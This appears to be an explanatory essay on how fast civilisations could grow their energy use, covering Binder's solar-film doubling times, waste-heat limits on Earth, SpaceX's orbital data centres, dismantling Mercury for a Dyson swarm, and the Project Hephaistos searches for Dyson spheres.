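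The key quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel lasts one year and is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In a sunny place, a square metre would deliver 40 watts on average.

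The rest of the system, which includes cables, converters and usually batteries, is heavier. For the batteries, Binder chooses a type that stores energy by turning iron oxide into iron. The table gives his results for four versions. The last column includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in processing.

| Version | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
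|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Factories matter so much because a fast-growing economy cannot spread the energy they took to build over decades of use. If the system grows at a rate λ per day, Binder's limit is

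Tλ + Mλ² = 1,

where T is the payback time without factories and M measures how much energy the factories embody. For the last version, T is 10.4 days and M is 154 days squared. The solution is growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays stretch that to 16.

At 16 days per doubling, humanity's energy supply would grow 526-fold in five months, enough to reach Type I. Binder presents this as a limit on how fast energy could grow, not a forecast. He assumes abundant robot labour, perovskite panels that work at scale, and parts that move to the next factory almost as soon as they are finished. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

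Industries other than energy may limit growth. When Binder made energy free in his model of today's economy, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then became the limit. He also suspects that robots and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because of their long supply chains.

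Coordination becomes more valuable in such an economy because delays slow growth sharply. Energy spent L days before a panel starts work could have grown by a factor of e^(λL) in the meantime, at rate λ. A one-year wait for permits or a grid connection would lengthen the doubling time of the last version from about two weeks to about 100 days. Some American utilities already report waits of several years. AI that settled land rights and connections quickly would greatly speed up energy growth.

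Land and materials would stop the growth before Type I. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's panels would yield 6 × 10^15 watts, which gives a K of 0.98. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs could avoid caesium. Binder's figures put known copper resources at 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for about 1.7 × 10^15 watts, or panels on less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would run short only after panels covered most of it.

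Getting 10^16 watts from these panels would take about half of Earth's entire surface, including a large part of the oceans. Two-layer panels at their theoretical limit would be nearly twice as efficient, but would still take about 90% of the land. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* points out that wildlife, farming and solar power all compete for the same light. There is plenty for all three at today's scale, but there wouldn't be if solar power supplied 10^16 watts.

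### The limit that heat sets on Earth

Fusion reactors would take up much less land than solar panels, but they would add heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. When the planet is in balance,

S(1 − A)/4 + P/(4πR²) = 5.67 × 10^-8 × T⁴.

The left side is the heat that each square metre of the planet gains, and the right side is the heat it radiates at temperature T. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre), A is the fraction that Earth reflects (about 0.3), P is the power that people release as new heat, and R is Earth's radius.

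Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, which gives it a radiating temperature of 255 kelvin, the temperature a distant observer would measure. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. Humanity's current power use of 19 terawatts adds less than 0.04 watts per square metre. Type I power use would add 20 watts per square metre, raising the radiating temperature to 260 kelvin.

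The surface would probably warm by much more than five degrees. Twenty watts per square metre has about the same effect as doubling carbon dioxide five times. At the usual estimate of three degrees per doubling, the warming would be around 15 degrees, even without any carbon emissions.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025), Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially. They found that at about 1% growth a year, waste heat could make such a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the growth starting, whether the energy came from the planet or its star. For Earth, a simple calculation shows that after about 880 years of 1% annual growth, humanity would be using energy as fast as the planet absorbs it from sunlight.

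Solar power avoids the problem of waste heat up to a point. Dark ground absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it and immediately turns it into heat. If a solar panel covers that ground, some of the same energy runs a factory before becoming heat, so the total heat released barely changes. A civilisation could in principle reach Type I this way without warming the planet, since the 10^16 watts required is only about 8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

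Solar panels on bright ground add heat because they absorb light the ground would have reflected. Desert sand might reflect 35% of the light, and a panel only 10%. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand would, while Binder's design delivers 40 watts of electricity. The added heat is a little less than 50 watts, because some of the reflected light would have warmed the atmosphere on its way out. But a desert full of panels could still heat the planet about as much as a fusion plant with the same output. Solar power collected in orbit and beamed to the ground would also add heat.

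A civilisation could cancel the heat from Type I power by reflecting sunlight back into space. It would have to reflect 20 watts per square metre, 20 times the amount in the earlier aerosol cooling example, for as long as the reactors ran. Every country would depend on that cooling, so the civilisation would need far more reliable agreements than humanity has today, as well as far more energy.

### Data centres in orbit

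Computing is the easiest energy use to move off the planet, because satellites can send back answers and leave the heat in space. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, now called Starmind. The company called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX thus treats AI as a reason to use more energy, whereas proponents of coordination argue that AI could reduce how much a civilisation needs.

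The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved the plan with conditions on 25 November 2026. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or lose the licence. SpaceX must also submit a final debris plan before using orbits above 600 kilometres, where four of the six approved altitude bands lie. Amazon, which opposed the application, had called it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

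Musk has said the first satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) notes that the approval does not mean any Starmind satellite is operating yet. Among SpaceX's competitors, Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, and 12 satellites in a Chinese constellation have begun operating and have run a language model.

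Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the first model as a 150-kilowatt satellite. A constellation of a million would use 150 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. That would be a huge change for the computing industry, but it would raise humanity's K by only 0.0003. Reaching Type II would take almost 700 trillion such constellations.

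Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the cost of data centres in orbit and on the ground. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets almost continuous sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, but launching it adds to the cost. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs about $38 billion over five years in an ordinary grid-connected data centre. In orbit it would cost $48 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, and $35 billion if they cost $100. Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram.

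The case therefore depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought calculates that launches would cost about $93 per kilogram if each of the rocket's two stages flew ten times. When Forethought published the assessment in May 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not yet recovered and reused an upper stage.

Cooling data centres in orbit is less of an obstacle than many critics assume. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw of Rendezvous Robotics compares the servers to "little volcanoes" because no air carries their heat away, but they can still lose it by radiation. A panel at 60 °C radiates about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a 150-kilowatt satellite needs a little over 100 square metres of panel, plus some extra to shed heat from the Sun and Earth. Forethought expects these lightweight radiators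 to account for 2–5% of total costs, although nobody has yet used any this light on the necessary scale.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do in a data centre on the ground, so the panels and radiators that served those chips go to waste. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9% of their computing power each year, which would require nearly 40% more supporting hardware over five years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Will we really put data centers in space* thinks even this assumption is too optimistic, and argues that the cost model allows too little for propulsion, guidance and testing.

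Assuming AI does not transform the economy first, Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could take much of the new capacity in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, more than 1,000 launches in 2031 put about 4 gigawatts into orbit. By then, companies may have built 100 gigawatts on the ground.

### Taking Mercury apart

Reaching Type II would require solar collectors around most of the Sun. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that advanced civilisations might build such a system, now known as a Dyson sphere. Most designs are swarms of separate collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable.

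Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but few people have worked out how hard such projects would be. It proposes that researchers define one project exactly, state their assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AIs, and estimate the time and resources required. The only public example it could think of was Binder's work on energy.

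Epoch AI's best evidence that this kind of forecasting can work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, which he made 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that a list of failures might be less flattering. It also answers the objection that nobody can model superintelligence by arguing that if a billion AIs with the abilities of top human experts could finish a project in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. But cleverer AIs might also finish a project that the expert-level AIs couldn't, because they might find a design that the others missed.

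For a Dyson swarm, part of the difficulty is easy to calculate. The material has to come from somewhere, and Mercury is the usual choice because it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and has weak gravity. Treating the planet as a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity is

E = 3GM² / 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant. This comes to 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Humanity's present power supply would need about 3 billion years to provide it, while the Sun emits that much in 78 minutes.

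Even a plan that avoided lifting anything twice, using a launcher that wasted no energy, could not reduce this figure for a given mass of rock. The figure averages 5.4 billion joules per tonne, somewhat less than the minimum of 6.6 billion needed to separate a tonne of iron from its oxide.

Engineers could lift less of Mercury, however. The whole planet, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide about 8 kilograms of material per square metre, and collectors as light as Binder's film would use just over 1% of that. If such thin collectors could survive so close to the Sun, the energy needed for lifting would fall nearly 50-fold, but it would still equal what humanity now uses in about 60 million years.

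Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed a way round this in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). A small group of machines on Mercury would launch some rock and turn it into solar collectors, which would power the launch of more rock to make more collectors, and so on. According to Epoch AI, the paper combined this procedure with a published design for self-copying probes, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

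Decades could be enough because the available power would grow. The table shows how long it would take to lift all of Mercury, starting with one gigawatt (about the output of a large power station), if all the power went into lifting.

| Doubling time of the power supply | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| No growth | 57 trillion years |
| 10 years | about 420 years |
| 1 year | about 45 years |
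| 1 month | about 4 years |

When the supply grows by repeated doubling, the last doubling provides half of the energy, so the starting size matters little. Starting with a megawatt would add only ten doublings, and using only a tenth of the power for lifting would add three or four. The outcome depends more on whether the machines can keep doubling, which nobody has shown. Parts of Mercury's surface reach 430 °C by day. A factory there would have to make nearly all of its own parts, including chips, from local rock, because waiting for a rocket from Earth to bring a missing part could halt the process.

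Coordination is essential at the start, because thousands of processes have to fit together before the machines can make their first copy. If one gigawatt eventually led to control of the Sun's output, its leverage would be about 4 × 10^17, far more than that of any asteroid mission. Its energy-equivalent factor would still be 1, because the growing swarm would have to supply all the energy for the lifting. Coordination would therefore start and speed up energy growth, but could not replace it.

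The trillions of collectors in a finished swarm would have to coordinate to avoid hitting one another. Signals would take more than six minutes to cross the swarm, so each collector would have to steer largely by itself.

### What searches for Dyson spheres have found

If other civilisations had built Dyson spheres, astronomers might be able to detect them. A Dyson sphere has to release as much energy as it absorbs. Collectors near room temperature would radiate mainly in the infrared, so the star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in infrared. Astronomers have searched for this pattern since the first infrared survey of the whole sky in the 1980s but have confirmed no examples.

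The best-known recent search for Dyson spheres is Project Hephaistos, which in 2024 picked out seven candidates from 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years. All seven were red dwarfs, the smallest and most common type of star. The team had already rejected some natural explanations, such as discs of warm dust.

Other astronomers soon suspected that distant galaxies were responsible. A galaxy full of hot dust shines brightly in infrared, and if it lies almost exactly behind a star, an infrared telescope may see the two as one object. Such alignments are rare, but a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur about five times among 5 million stars. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources very close to three of the candidates, labelled A, B and G. This fits the galaxy explanation, because many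 galaxies are strong radio sources and red dwarfs seldom are.

*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) examined the source near G more closely and suggested that background galaxies might explain all seven candidates. In July 2026, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reported on nine candidates, including newer ones but not G. It compared each star's precise position with the centre of its infrared glow and checked older images for neighbours.

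| Candidates | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| B and C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| H and J | Marginal |
| D, E, F and I | None obvious |

The last four are not good evidence of alien engineering. Old images can miss a faint galaxy behind a candidate, and several similar candidates have already turned out to have one. New observations could settle most of these cases.

If all the candidates prove to be false alarms, and the search would have identified every Dyson sphere among its 5 million stars, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one. A galaxy of 100 billion stars could still contain up to 60,000 Dyson spheres. The real upper limit is higher, because the search would miss spheres that cover little of their star or release their heat at very low temperatures.

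Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, which counts against the combined claim that civilisations are common, last a long time and usually expand. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. They also call it a mistake to conclude that humanity is alone, because astronomers have barely searched for most kinds of evidence.

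Supporters of coordination would like the silence to mean that advanced civilisations learn restraint. But if civilisations are extremely rare, or usually destroy themselves early, astronomers would also expect to find nothing. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them made it more likely:

new odds = old odds × (chance of silence under the first ÷ chance of silence under the second).

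Restraint, rarity and early extinction all make silence nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio between any two is close to 1. Someone who thought restraint unlikely before the searches has no reason to think it more likely than the other two now.

The searches narrow each explanation a little. A civilisation that restrains its growth must do so before it uses most of its star's power, or else hide the heat. Even a compact city-state that used all the energy of its planetary system would be visible unless it was very cold. Extinction would usually have to come before a civilisation built a Dyson sphere, because traces of technology can outlast their makers, as Vidal and colleagues note.

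Gurovich offers another explanation, that no civilisation can reach Type II. On his straight-line fit to humanity's energy use, reaching it would take 1.6 × 10^15 years, about 100,000 times the age of the universe, and he rules out sustained exponential growth because of waste heat and limited resources. But sixty years of data from one planet are weak evidence about a project in space, and waste heat limits energy use far more tightly on a planet's surface than around a star. A single confirmed Dyson sphere would refute his explanation and show that at least one civilisation had wanted that much energy.
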